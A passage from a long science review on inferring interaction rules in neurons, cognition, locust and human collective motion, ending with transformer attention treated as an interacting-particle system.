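For the planted-rule test, the researchers simulated 50 fish with random errors in their headings. Each fish turned away from any neighbour in an inner zone. If that zone was empty, it aligned with neighbours in a middle zone and moved towards those in an outer one. The method recovered the three zones, including when the researchers changed the zones' size or shape or added a blind spot. It also recovered the average number of interacting neighbours in simulations that capped this number at values from 3 to 23, but only when the network was also given each neighbour's rank by distance.

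These results are good evidence that the method can find zones and count neighbours. But all the simulated fish swam at the same constant speed, so the test did not check the most interesting finding about real zebrafish, that their interactions depend on speed. The readable network also assumes that a fish combines separate responses to individual neighbours, and its slightly lower accuracy suggests that this assumption is incomplete.

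### Graph networks for simulated neurons

With neurons, researchers may need to infer who is connected to whom as well as the interaction rule. Allier, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural networks uncover structure and functions*, attempt to recover both from activity alone. A graph neural network represents the system as points joined by links and computes how signals along the links change each point. Theirs learns an equation of this form:

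dxᵢ/dt = φ(aᵢ, xᵢ) + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ ψ(aᵢ, aⱼ, xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the activity of neuron i, and Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j. The function φ describes how a neuron's activity changes without input, and ψ describes the signal that one neuron sends to another. Both are small neural networks shared by all the neurons. Each neuron also gets a pair of numbers, aᵢ, which lets φ and ψ differ between neurons. Training adjusts φ, ψ, Wᵢⱼ and aᵢ together until the equation predicts how fast each neuron's activity changes. Neurons of the same type end up with similar values of aᵢ, so plotting these values reveals the types.

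The first test used 1,000 simulated neurons of four types and 100,000 time points without noise. The learned connection strengths accounted for essentially all the variation in the true ones (R² = 1.00), and the method classified every neuron correctly. When the researchers forced it to treat all neurons as identical, R² fell to 0.92 and its forecasts became much worse. From a new starting state, the full model's forecasts had an R² of 0.94 after 400 time steps but 0.36 after 800, because small errors accumulated.

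The method still recovered the connections and functions when the signal was only about ten times as strong as the noise. It could also recover a network with only 5 per cent of the possible connections, if training penalised unnecessary ones. In another test, a hidden input that varied over time strengthened or weakened the signals reaching half of 2,048 neurons. The method recovered both the input and the connections with an R² of 0.99.

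The signalling functions were harder to recover when they depended on both the sending and the receiving neuron. Allier and colleagues used a program to turn the learned curves into formulas, and some of the results were:

| True signalling function | Recovered formula |
|---|---|
| tanh(x) − 0.027x | tanh(x) − 0.028x |
| tanh(0.5x) − 0.040x | 0.67 tanh(x) |
| tanh(0.25x) − 0.027x | tanh(0.163x) |
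| tanh(0.125x) − 0.040x | tanh(0.081x) |

The function tanh rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1. Twelve of the 16 true functions had a second term, and the recovered formula lacked it in nine of those 12. The R² for the connections was still 0.99, so a method can identify the connections almost perfectly and give the wrong formula for the signals.

### Searching for an equation

A program produced these formulas by symbolic regression, which combines operations such as addition and tanh and looks for a short formula that fits the data. Sparse regression is more restricted because researchers list the terms that might appear in the equation, and a program looks for a few that predict the data well.

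Suppose the true rule is dx/dt = −2x, and noisy measurements at x = 1, 2 and 3 give rates of −2.1, −3.9 and −6.2. If the candidate terms include a constant, x and x², the equation dx/dt = −0.8 − 1.05x − 0.25x² fits all three points exactly. The best equation with only the x term, dx/dt = −2.04x, misses each point slightly. But at x = 10, where the true rate is −20, the short equation predicts −20.4 and the longer one predicts −36.3. A penalty on extra terms favours the short equation.

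This works only if the list contains the right terms and the variable in the equation can be measured. The second condition is a problem in psychology, since nobody can directly measure how much a rat values a lever. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* describes how to get around this by fitting a neural network to behaviour first, then using the network to find the equations.

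### Tiny recurrent networks

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, used networks small enough to understand, often with only one to four units. A recurrent network carries its activity over from one step to the next, so it can store information about earlier events. Each network took an animal's or person's previous choice and its result as input, and output the probability of each possible next choice.

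They analysed eight datasets from six tasks. In one task, two monkeys made 15,500 choices between two options, one rewarded 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and the odds switched without warning. Four rats made 33,957 choices in another dataset. On the animal data, they compared the networks with more than 30 established models. The networks predicted choices better than any established model with the same number of internal variables, although some of the improvements were modest. Two units were enough for most of the animal tasks, and four were best for the hardest one. The networks needed 5 to 20 units for the human data, which came from between 918 and 1,961 people per task.

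With one unit, the network's whole state comes down to the strength of its preference:

L = ln[P(option A) / P(option B)]

An L of 0 means no preference, and an L of 2 means an 88 per cent chance of choosing A. Plotting how L changes after each kind of result shows the strategy. An ideal reasoner who knows that one option is always better should treat a failure of A as evidence for B. The network fitted to a monkey's choices instead drifted towards no preference after failures, as a simple trial-and-error learner would. In a two-unit network, the value of an unrewarded option drifted towards the value of the other option rather than towards zero. A standard model with this effect added predicted choices almost as well as the network.

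The same analysis works on artificial systems. Other researchers had trained a recurrent network to earn rewards and concluded from its choices that it planned ahead using a model of the task. Ji-An and colleagues trained a similar network and plotted how its preferences changed. The pattern looked much more like that of a reasoner estimating which option was currently better.

The researchers also tested the tiny networks on simulated learners with known strategies. The networks predicted the learners' choices as well as the models that generated them, and the best network had the same number of internal variables as the true model. The main drawback is that a network needed 500 to 3,000 choices per individual to beat the established models. In one task, the researchers reduced this from 3,000 to 350 by first training a large network on data from all the animals and then training the tiny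 networks to imitate it.

### Programs written by language models

In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) searched for computer programs that describe how an individual learns from rewards. A language model proposes changes to existing programs, their system scores each new program by how well it predicts real choices, and the language model then modifies the best ones. The programs beat the best handcrafted models for all three species studied but were less accurate than neural networks.

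In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, a successor to that work, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) applied a stronger search to five datasets from people, monkeys, rats and flies. They scored each model by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the choices actually made. For two choices given probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is the square root of 0.36, or 60 per cent. The best programs beat handcrafted models by 5.8 percentage points for people, 1.4 for rats in a two-step task, and about 0.5 on each of the other three datasets. On average, they did about as well as neural networks.

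By a standard estimate of the effort needed to understand code, these programs were almost 13 times as demanding as the handcrafted models. Kasenberg and colleagues therefore ran a second search for simpler programs that kept at least a set share of the improvement. When they required only half of it, the resulting programs were simpler than the handcrafted models and usually still predicted better.

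Code can be readable and still be misleading. In the human task, people chose repeatedly among four options that paid between 1 and 100 points. The programs seemed to adjust an option's value gradually, as standard models do. If an option has a value of 40 and pays 80, a standard learner might raise its value to 50. But after automatically deleting parts of the code, the researchers found that replacing the old value with 80 worked as well. This suggests that people remembered the latest reward rather than gradually learning an average.

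Two of the programs also made the unexpected prediction that, after a long run of choosing one option, a single switch could erase the habit of choosing it. This matched the data, in which people became more likely to return to an option as the run grew to about five choices, and then less likely as it grew longer. The discovery is useful, but it comes from the same dataset as the programs, so a new experiment would provide stronger evidence.

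Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) point out in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* that a program can also score well by using the result of a choice to predict the choice itself. Their system scrambles the data from later trials and rejects any program whose current prediction changes. It also tries to remove parameters that rise and fall together across people, since the data cannot separate their effects. With these checks, the programs it found still outperformed standard models of planning, learning and memory. Without the first check, the programs tended to rely on later data, and their parameters were less consistently related to separate psychological measures.

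### Why a planted rule is easier to find

Although failing a planted-rule test is a clear warning, passing one shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold. Allier and colleagues generated their data with an equation that their network could represent, in which each neuron adds up weighted signals from the others. They also gave the network the activity of every neuron, whereas real recordings miss most cells, which can lead researchers to infer connections that do not exist. The hidden input in their simulation was a smaller problem because the network's design allowed for the way it changed the strength of incoming signals. The researchers say real applications will also have to deal with changing connections, delays, diffusing chemicals and indirect measurements of activity.

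Several rules may also fit real behaviour equally well. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) studied risky decisions using both people's choices and records of them thinking aloud. Adding these records improved predictions on new data. For 69.4 per cent of participants, it also led the search to a different class of model from the one found using choices alone.

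Kasenberg and colleagues treat their programs as hypotheses. They suggest looking in the brain for the new variables in the programs, and disturbing particular brain regions to see whether this changes behaviour in the same way as altering the corresponding part of the program.

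## Testing rules by experiment: retinal waves, the fly's compass and locust swarms

When several rules fit the same data, researchers can look for a situation where they predict different results. They may also need to separate causes that normally occur together. For example, locusts in dense swarms usually march in the same direction, so researchers cannot tell from watching a swarm whether a locust responds to the number of its neighbours or to how closely their directions match. In virtual reality, researchers can change one and hold the other constant.

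### Retinal waves

A model also gains support when researchers later discover something it requires. In the 1970s, theorists tried to explain how neighbouring cells in the retina come to connect to neighbouring cells in the brain. Their models used a form of Hebbian learning, in which a synapse grows stronger when the cells it connects are active together.

Suppose a brain cell receives weak signals from three retinal cells, A, B and C. A and B are neighbours, and C is on the far side of the retina. If A and B often fire together, they can make the brain cell fire, which strengthens both of their synapses. C usually fires without them, and its signal is too weak to make the brain cell fire, so it eventually loses its connection. This process works only if neighbours tend to fire together. It starts before the animal can see, so something other than light has to make them do so.

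In the 1990s, researchers found that waves of activity sweep across the developing retina in random directions before its light-sensitive cells are mature. In *When is self-organization a mechanism in brain development?* (The Transmitter, 2026), the neurobiologist P. Robin Hiesinger calls the theorists' prediction surprisingly accurate.

Finding the waves left open whether the brain uses them. Massive Science reports that neurons in the visual system did not connect properly when Marla Feller's group abolished the waves in 2016. But abolishing the waves changed the amount of activity as well as its timing, and the cells might only need to be active to connect properly. The National Eye Institute describes an experiment on newborn mice that bears more directly on timing. Researchers recorded a single retinal cell and the cells around it while tracking changes in the cell's shape, and related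 its growth to how closely it fired in time with the waves.

Hiesinger argues that self-organisation of this kind should count as a mechanism. The waves need no input from outside the retina, so in one sense they belong to the genetic programme. But he questions whether wiring that depends on spontaneous activity and Hebbian learning is truly encoded in the genes. The term "self-organisation" only labels the result unless there is a rule behind it. His argument is convincing for retinal waves because researchers can state the rule and interfere with the process.

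### How a ring attractor holds a direction

The cortex also forms patterns of activity before the eyes open. One proposed explanation is that neurons excite nearby neurons and inhibit those further away. If the patterns came from the input instead, uniform stimulation should produce uniform activity. Neuroscience News' *Brain's Self-Organization is Key to Development* describes a test on young ferrets that used optogenetics, a technique for controlling genetically modified neurons with light. Uniform stimulation produced varied, patchy patterns in the cortex, as expected if the proposed wiring is right.

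On a circle, similar wiring can store a direction. A ring attractor is a network of neurons arranged as a circle that holds one bump of activity standing for a direction. The circle describes the connections, and the cells themselves can be anywhere. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *Allocentric flocking*, use a rate equation that in its simplest form is:

duᵢ/dt = −uᵢ + (1/N) Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ F(uⱼ) + hᵢ

Here uᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, N is the number of neurons, and hᵢ is input from the senses. The first term makes the voltage fade if nothing sustains it. F turns a neuron's voltage into its output, which is close to +1 if the voltage is clearly positive and close to −1 if it is clearly negative. The strength of each connection depends on the angle between the directions that the two neurons represent:

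Jᵢⱼ = cos(αᵢ − αⱼ)

Neurons less than 90 degrees apart excite each other, and those more than 90 degrees apart inhibit each other.

For example, a ring of six neurons could represent 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees, with those at 300, 0 and 60 active. The signals from the whole ring add up to 0.67 at the neuron for 0 degrees and 0.33 at each of its two active neighbours. At the neurons for 120, 180 and 240 degrees, they add up to −0.33, −0.67 and −0.33. Each neuron's input therefore keeps it in its current state, and the bump persists without sensory input. A bump centred on any of the other five neurons would also persist, so the ring can store any of the six directions.

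The fly's compass cannot store two opposite directions at once. If only the neurons at 0 and 180 degrees are active, the signals to every neuron cancel and both bumps of activity fade. Any slight imbalance then grows into a single bump.

### The fly's compass

In fruit flies, part of this circuit is physically a ring. Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman imaged it in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015). Each fly walked on a ball with its head held still under a microscope, surrounded by a virtual scene that moved as the fly turned. The neurons they recorded have branches that divide the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the brain, into 16 wedges. A single bump of activity moved around the ring as the fly's heading changed.

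In darkness, the bump still followed the fly's turns and persisted when the fly stood still, so it was not just a direct response to the scene. This is good evidence that the network can hold a direction by itself, although it does not show how the neurons are connected.

Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) tested the wiring in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*. In flies flying with their heads fixed, they used light to activate neurons at a chosen place on the ring away from the existing bump. If inhibition reached only nearby cells, two bumps far enough apart might coexist, or the old bump might slide around the ring towards the new one. If inhibition reached the whole ring, a strong new bump should suppress the old one wherever it was. The artificial bump replaced the existing one, and the circuit then maintained it naturally. Kim and colleagues concluded that the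 network combines local excitation with inhibition across the ring.

In *The neuroanatomical ultrastructure and function of a biological ring attractor* (2020), Turner-Evans and colleagues provided a separate check by using electron microscopy to trace synapses between the types of cell involved. They found connections suited to maintaining the bump in darkness, moving it when the fly turns and tying it to visual landmarks, as well as some that the theory had not predicted. Imaging, stimulation and anatomy have different weaknesses, so their agreement is strong evidence that this part of the fly's brain is a ring attractor.

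The fly's compass is a network that represents the fly's own heading. Researchers studying locusts have proposed that a similar network represents the directions of an animal's neighbours and determines where the animal goes.

### Locusts in Kenya

In the Vicsek model, order appears as density rises. In 2006, researchers reported this transition in young desert locusts walking around a ring-shaped arena. Locusts became a standard example of the Vicsek rule in animals.

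Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues (2025) point out in *The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts* that this evidence does not separate the effect of density from that of order.

They first had to find out which senses matter. In February 2020, during a major outbreak, they caught flightless young locusts from marching bands in Kenya, altered their senses and put them back:

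| Treatment | Locusts | Direction after release |
|---|---|---|
| Handled, senses intact | 110 | With the band |
| Antennae clipped, to remove smell | 89 | With the band |
| Upper edges of the eyes and the simple eyes painted, to block polarised light | 54 | With the band |
| Eyes painted completely | 114 | Random |

Blinded locusts still moved, and neighbours often bumped into them, but in many cases the contact didn't give them a direction to follow. Sayin and colleagues conclude that vision is necessary and sufficient for marching together. The field experiment shows only that it is necessary, because the sighted locusts could also feel their neighbours. The evidence that vision is sufficient comes from the laboratory, where the neighbours were images.

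### Separating density from order

In the virtual-reality system, a real locust walked freely while a device kept it in place by compensating for its movement. Projectors surrounded it with a three-dimensional swarm of virtual locusts marching at constant speed. The researchers tested 64 combinations of density and order. Density ranged from 1 to 64 locusts per square metre, slightly beyond the range in the 2006 experiment, and order from 0 (random directions) to 1 (perfect alignment).

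An alignment rule predicts that a locust should follow a crowded, loosely ordered swarm more accurately than a sparse one with the same order, because it averages the headings of more neighbours. The average of 16 independent headings has a quarter of the random error of a single heading.

In 421 trials, the locusts' alignment with the swarm depended strongly on the swarm's order but not significantly on its density. They walked about the same total distance in all conditions, but in ordered swarms they took straighter paths and ended up further from where they started, by as much as 46 metres. Even very sparse neighbours had this effect if they all marched the same way.

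The experiment averaged only six or seven trials per combination, so it could have missed a small effect of density. But any such effect must be much weaker than the effect of order, which was clear in the same data. A more important limitation is that the virtual locusts did not respond to the real one. Order in a real swarm arises because every animal influences others, and this experiment removed that feedback to isolate one animal's response.

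The 2006 experiment did include the feedback, so Sayin and colleagues reanalysed its data. After accounting for the statistical effects of comparing groups of different sizes, they found that order was independent of density there too. Such effects can be large. If each locust on a ring walked clockwise or anticlockwise at random, independently of the others, the average order would be 0.375 in groups of four and about 0.1 in groups of 64. Iain Couzin worked on both experiments. "Things we thought we saw weren't there," he says in Wright's *Desert Locusts Follow Unexpected Motion Rules* (2025).

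### Moving dots and solitary locusts

The locusts could also have been responding to optic flow, the movement of the whole visual scene. Many animals turn in the direction of a large moving pattern, a reflex called the optomotor response. A marching swarm creates such a pattern, so researchers have long suspected that this reflex keeps groups aligned.

Locusts provide an unusually good test because their social behaviour depends on how they grow up. Locusts reared alone avoid others, while those reared in groups seek them out. If the reflex produces marching, group-reared locusts should respond more strongly to moving patterns.

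Sayin and colleagues showed 32 locusts, some solitary-reared and some group-reared, between 64 and 4,096 dots all moving in the same direction. Both kinds turned with the dots, and the solitary-reared locusts responded slightly more. The researchers then put 34 solitary-reared and 32 group-reared locusts into a perfectly ordered virtual swarm. Only the group-reared locusts aligned with it.

This shows that the reflex alone does not make a locust march. Group-reared locusts might still combine the reflex with an attraction to others that solitary-reared locusts lack.

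Another set of trials suggested how attraction could lead to alignment. When the researchers placed 21 locusts just behind a virtual band moving away from them, the locusts aligned and marched about as far as they did inside a full swarm. Locusts also closely followed a single virtual neighbour, and 2,000 real locusts in an arena pursued their neighbours in a similar way. As with the golden shiners and mosquitofish, following a neighbour can produce alignment without an alignment rule.

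### Two neighbours and two bands

The ring-attractor model makes the more unusual prediction that an animal pursuing two targets that start close together in its view will head between them, then turn abruptly towards one. Sridhar, Li and colleagues (2021) developed and tested an earlier version of the model in *The geometry of decision-making in individuals and collectives*. In the model, each target activates the neurons that represent its direction. While the angle between the targets is small, the two groups of neurons excite each other, which keeps the animal heading between the targets. The angle widens as the animal approaches, until the groups inhibit each other. One group then silences the other, and the animal turns. Mathematicians call such a sudden change in behaviour a bifurcation.

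Sridhar and colleagues let single flies and locusts approach identical black pillars in virtual reality. Most headed between two pillars, then chose one when the angle between the pillars, as seen by the animal, reached about 110 degrees for flies and 90 degrees for locusts. If the pillars were 2 metres apart, a locust on the midline would choose about 1 metre from the line joining them. Locusts can distinguish objects only about 2 degrees apart, so poor eyesight does not explain why they waited. About 30 per cent of the animals went straight to one pillar, which the model can reproduce if individuals differ in how sharply their neurons are tuned to direction.

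Sayin and colleagues adapted this test to marching locusts. In one experiment, a real locust followed two virtual locusts that marched side by side, with different gaps between them. In another, it stood midway between two virtual bands that marched in parallel. The rival explanations predict:

| | Behind two widely spaced locusts | Between two bands |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment rule | March parallel to them | March parallel to the bands |
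| Optic flow | March parallel to them | March parallel to the bands |
| Ring attractor | Choose one and follow it | Turn towards one band |

An alignment model that includes attraction makes the same prediction for the two bands, because the pulls from the two sides cancel and leave only alignment.

When the two virtual locusts were close together, the 11 real locusts tested tended to follow from a position between them. When the gap was wide, they followed one or the other. The ring-attractor model predicts this switch, but not the gap in centimetres at which it happens, because distances in the simulations are in arbitrary units.

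In the second experiment, the researchers tested 50 locusts with the bands either 8 or 50 centimetres away on each side. Each virtual locust disappeared after a tenth of a second, which prevented the real one from fixing on an individual but preserved the flow and position of each band. The real locusts mostly walked directly towards one of the bands, at right angles to the direction of the march.

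This result is the strongest evidence against both alignment and optic flow, because the locust had clear information about the direction of the march and mostly did not follow it. It does not exclude every model with an alignment term. If attraction is much stronger than alignment and increases at short range, a small step towards one band could break the tie. The alignment rule would add little to such a model, though.

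### How physicists responded

Some physicists defended the Vicsek model. In Wright's article, Alexandre Solon says that nobody would expect it to describe such situations accurately. He regards it as a model of universal properties, which can predict the transition to collective motion in many cases. He is not surprised that a single locust facing complex stimuli requires a more detailed model. Suraj Shankar agrees that the Vicsek model is meant for generic phenomena, but welcomes the experiments as a way to learn how a simple model is wrong and make it useful.

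This is a fair defence of the model as physics, but it does not restore the evidence from locusts, because the reanalysis found no density transition in the experiment that had seemed to show one. The Vicsek model remains the usual point of comparison, and *Statistical Physics of Fish Collective Motion* (2026) describes it as a reference paradigm for data-driven work.

Sayin and colleagues suggest that their findings raise doubts about the standard approach to animal groups in general, but they studied only one species. The pigeons discussed earlier showed a strong alignment response, so each species needs its own test.

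### Flocking without an alignment rule

A model of one locust's choices may not explain how a band marches together. Salahshour and Couzin therefore simulated groups in which each agent had a ring attractor and was attracted to the others. The agents had no information about their neighbours' headings. Whether the group moved together depended on how the ring represented directions.

An egocentric bearing is relative to the animal's own heading, and an allocentric bearing is relative to something fixed, such as a distant landmark. Suppose an animal is facing 30 degrees clockwise from north and sees a neighbour 50 degrees to its right. The egocentric bearing is 50 degrees, and the allocentric bearing, measured from north, is 80 degrees. If the animal turns 20 degrees to the right, the egocentric bearing falls to 30 degrees, but the allocentric bearing is still 80 degrees.

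Even a lone agent moves differently depending on whether its ring is egocentric or allocentric. If the bump on an egocentric ring stays slightly to the left of straight ahead, the agent keeps turning left and walks in a circle. The circle's radius is the agent's speed divided by the bump's angle in radians, so a speed of 10 units per step and an angle of 0.1 radians give a radius of 100 units. On an allocentric ring, a bump that stays in place makes the agent walk in a straight line.

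In groups of 80, agents with egocentric rings never moved together as a whole, and they collapsed into a nearly stationary clump when attraction was strong enough. Agents with allocentric rings wandered separately when attraction was weak, marched together when it was moderate and formed a clump when it was strong. They did not need to agree on which way was north, but marching required low noise in the ring, because an agent has to hold its bump steady for long enough to travel with the others.

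Salahshour and Couzin also set all the connections within each ring to zero, leaving only the attraction between agents. The groups collapsed into clumps, which is evidence that flocking in the model depends on the ring's dynamics as well as on attraction.

Flocking required allocentric bearings in both versions of the model, which use different equations for the neurons. In one version, agents that switched rapidly and at random between allocentric and egocentric bearings could flock more steadily than purely allocentric ones. The two versions also differ in ways that experiments could check. Noisy neurons make an animal wander at random in one version but keep it still in the other, and groups that mill around in a circle appeared in only one version.

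Neither the simulated groups nor the locusts in the new data showed a transition at a particular density. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because every agent in the basic model is attracted to every other agent at any distance. Spreading the agents out therefore does not reduce the number of neighbours each one responds to. The main results still held in a version where attraction fades with distance.

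The Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *When minds align* (2025) suggests that collective motion could have evolved easily from navigation circuits that solitary ancestors already had. The solitary-reared locusts fit this idea reasonably well. They presumably navigate with similar circuits but do not march with others, so growing up in a group might mainly change how strongly a locust is attracted to other locusts.

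### Agents that try to keep their distance

Other models also produce alignment without an alignment rule. *Swarming and Flocking Unified Through Aggregation* (2025) derives it from the tendency to gather. *A Mechanistic Model for Collective Motion from Sensorimotor Regularities* (Mengers, Cao and Brock, 2026) starts from what an animal can see and how fast it can turn, and does not assume a ring attractor.

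Each of their 250 simulated agents sees the direction and apparent size of its neighbours within a limited field of view. From these, it estimates where the neighbours are and how uncertain each estimate is. It then moves to reduce a single cost:

g = Σⱼ E[ |distance to neighbour j − d₀| ]

Here d₀ is a preferred distance, set to 50 times an agent's radius, and E is the average over all the positions that the agent considers possible. Suppose an agent assigns equal probability to a neighbour being 40 or 60 radii away. Its best estimate is 50 radii, the preferred distance, but the expected error is still 10. Without a separate rule for either behaviour, the agent can reduce this error by moving to a position from which it can judge the distance better, and it tends to turn so that neighbours near the edge of its view stay visible.

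The groups formed rings, rotating clusters, lines and parallel streams, depending on the agents' eyesight, agility and memory. Agents with a 90-degree field of view and no memory of neighbours that had gone out of sight mostly followed whichever agent was directly ahead, and the group broke up into smaller groups whose members moved in the same direction. Agents that had the same field of view but remembered those neighbours formed a ring.

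Mengers and colleagues argue that their model is easier to test across species, because biologists can measure an animal's field of view or turning speed without watching it in a group. They have not yet compared the model's predictions with data from real animals. They acknowledge that each agent in the model responds to every neighbour it has an estimate for, even those hidden behind others, and that this probably favours ring-shaped groups.

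They are sceptical of the ring-attractor explanation. They argue that the evidence for ring attractors concerns the fruit fly's sense of its own heading, and that for almost all species that move in groups, nobody knows whether a similar circuit represents neighbours. This objection is reasonable because the locust experiments support the model's predictions about behaviour but included no neural recordings.

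### People in virtual crowds

Experiments on people point to a different visual rule. Dachner, Wirth and colleagues (2022), in *The visual coupling between neighbours explains local interactions underlying human 'flocking'*, asked volunteers wearing headsets to walk with a virtual crowd. In the first experiment, 12 volunteers walked behind two, four or eight virtual people, who all turned by 10 degrees after five seconds. The volunteers turned by 9.6 degrees on average when the crowd was 1.8 metres ahead and by 5.2 degrees when it was 8 metres ahead. The size of the crowd made no significant difference.

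In the second experiment, ten volunteers walked behind three rows of people, and only one row turned. The volunteers responded much less when another row was between them and the turning row, as one would expect if people respond to what they can see.

Dachner and colleagues explain this with two visual cues. If a neighbour straight ahead turns left, the neighbour's image drifts left. If a neighbour on the right turns left, the image grows. A walker who steers to cancel the drift and the growth will end up matching the neighbour's direction, without needing to know it. For one neighbour, the rule is:

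turning acceleration = −c₁ cos(β) × drift + c₂ sin(β) × growth

The angle β is the neighbour's direction measured from straight ahead, with positive values to the right, and c₁ and c₂ are constants fitted to earlier data. Only the drift counts when the neighbour is straight ahead (β = 0), and only the growth counts when the neighbour is directly to the right (β = 90 degrees). This model predicted the volunteers' paths better than the team's earlier model, in which walkers directly matched their neighbours' speeds and headings.

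The rule uses the visual motion of individual neighbours, while the dots in the locust experiment moved across the whole scene, so the two studies do not contradict each other. But they probably imply different behaviour for a walker between two parallel crowds. If the walker is already keeping pace, neither crowd's image drifts or grows, so the human model predicts that the walker will continue straight ahead. Locusts between two bands mostly turned towards one side. Repeating the two-band experiment with people would show whether the species differ.

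*Vision-based collective motion* (2024) develops another visual model, for locust-like agents that cannot measure distance by comparing the views from two eyes.

### What the experiments have not settled

The locust results do not single out a ring attractor. Salahshour (2026), in *Hydrodynamics of perceptual matter*, argues that other internal dynamics can play the same role if they settle quickly on one direction and treat all directions alike. He describes their effect on turning with a general formula. For a single neighbour at a given distance, it has the form:

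turning rate ∝ q₁ sin(θ − φ) + 2q₂ sin(2(θ − φ)) + …

The angle θ is the direction of the neighbour, φ is the animal's heading, and q₁, q₂ and so on depend on the animal's senses and how it makes decisions. The effects of several neighbours add up.

Applying this to the two-band experiment shows why many mechanisms could explain the result. With angles measured from the direction of the march, the bands are at 90 and −90 degrees, so their q₁ terms cancel and their q₂ terms add up to 4q₂ sin(2φ). If q₂ is positive and the later terms are small, a locust that strays slightly from the direction of the march keeps turning until it faces one of the bands. Any mechanism that meets these two conditions would have this effect, whether or not it involves a ring of neurons.

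Salahshour proposes arranging visual cues so that some terms cancel and others remain, which would let researchers measure the terms one at a time. These measurements could rule out whole families of mechanisms, but they could not distinguish between two mechanisms whose terms have the same values.

Choices among three targets may be more informative. Sridhar and colleagues found that flies and locusts first rule out one of the outer pillars and then choose between the remaining two. If each step is a fair choice, half of the animals should end up at the middle pillar and a quarter at each outer one. Sridhar and colleagues' model treats targets as points. In *A weighted model of perception and decision-making between targets of finite size*, Strickland and Bernoff (2026) gave the targets a width and found that this hardly changed the choice between two. With three targets, the sequence of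 choices disappeared, and a simulated animal with only a little noise in its movement strongly favoured the middle one. More noise restored the 1:2:1 split. Researchers could vary the width of the pillars to test which model describes real insects better.

The models also differ in memory. In the simulations by Mengers and colleagues, agents with a narrow view stay together only if they remember neighbours they can no longer see. The basic ring-attractor model has no memory of individual neighbours, although its activity bump can preserve a direction for a while. In the two-band experiment, locusts headed for a band even though each of its members vanished after a tenth of a second, so they did not need to track individuals. Hiding a whole band for longer would better test whether locusts remember where it was.

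More direct evidence would have to come from the locust's brain, but according to Sayin and colleagues, nobody has yet described the circuits for pursuing neighbours. If locusts use a ring attractor to choose between two virtual neighbours, recordings should show one bump of activity between them when they are close together, and the bump should jump towards one of them as they move apart.

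## Transformers modelled as interacting particles

Engineers wrote the rule by which tokens interact in a transformer, whereas researchers have to infer a locust's interaction rule from its behaviour. Anyone who has the model's weights can compute every step exactly, but it is hard to work out how thousands of tokens will behave together after dozens of layers. Some mathematicians therefore study this forward problem, much as physicists study flocks. They treat each token as a particle, each layer as a time step, and attention as the interaction rule.

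### Attention as an interaction rule

An attention head has three matrices, Q, K and V (for query, key and value), whose numbers come from training. Multiplying a token's list of numbers, xᵢ, by one of these matrices gives a new list. The head's output for token i is:

Attentionᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ

Aᵢⱼ = exp(β⟨Qxᵢ, Kxⱼ⟩) / Σₖ exp(β⟨Qxᵢ, Kxₖ⟩)

The inner product ⟨a, b⟩ multiplies the corresponding numbers in two lists and adds up the results. Here it measures how well token i's query matches token j's key. Aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j, and the weights each token gives add up to 1. A larger β makes the weights favour the best match more strongly. If there are only two tokens, and their keys have inner products of 1 and 0 with the query, their weights are 73 and 27 per cent when β is 1, and 99.3 and 0.7 per cent when β is 5.

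A transformer adds this output to the token's list and rescales lists to keep the numbers from growing too large. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, turn the process into an equation of motion. They give every token a length of 1, which makes it a point on a sphere in d dimensions, and they replace the layers with continuous time, t. They also set Q, K and V to the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged:

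dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ[(1/Zᵢ) Σⱼ exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩) xⱼ]

Zᵢ = Σₖ exp(β⟨xᵢ, xₖ⟩)

Pᵢ[y] = y − ⟨xᵢ, y⟩ xᵢ

Zᵢ makes the weights add up to 1, and Pᵢ removes the part of the motion that would take the token off the sphere. Because the tokens are vectors of length 1, the inner product of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for tokens that point the same way, 0 for tokens at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Each token therefore moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens, with the most weight on those that point in a similar direction.

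Geshkovski and colleagues compare this to the Vicsek model and to models of how opinions converge. Unlike a Vicsek particle, a token has no position separate from its direction, so the direction it adjusts also determines which tokens influence it most.

The simplified model leaves out a lot:

| Real transformer | Simplified model |
|---|---|
| Several heads per layer, each with learned weights | One head with no learned weights |
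| Weights that usually differ between layers | The same rule throughout |
| Feed-forward blocks of artificial neurons, which process each token separately | None |
| Masking, in models that write text, so that a token reads only itself and earlier tokens | Every token reads every other |
| Information about word order, sometimes built into attention | Order matters only if it affects the starting points |

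### Two tokens and the Kuramoto model

If each token has only two numbers, the sphere is a circle and a single angle, θᵢ, describes each token. If β is 0, a token gives equal weight to all n tokens. The equation then becomes:

dθᵢ/dt = −(1/n) Σⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)

*The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2026) explains that this is the Kuramoto model of coupled oscillators, in the case where they all have the same natural frequency. Physicists use the model to study synchronisation, such as when fireflies begin to flash together.

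For two tokens separated by an angle φ, each moves towards the other at a rate of ½ sin φ, so the gap changes as:

dφ/dt = −sin φ

For a starting gap of 90 degrees, the solution is tan(φ/2) = e^(−t). The gap falls to about 40 degrees at time 1, 15 degrees at time 2 and 6 degrees at time 3. Two exactly opposite tokens would stay where they are unless disturbed. A gap of 179 degrees takes about 4.7 units of time to shrink to 90 degrees and then closes as before.

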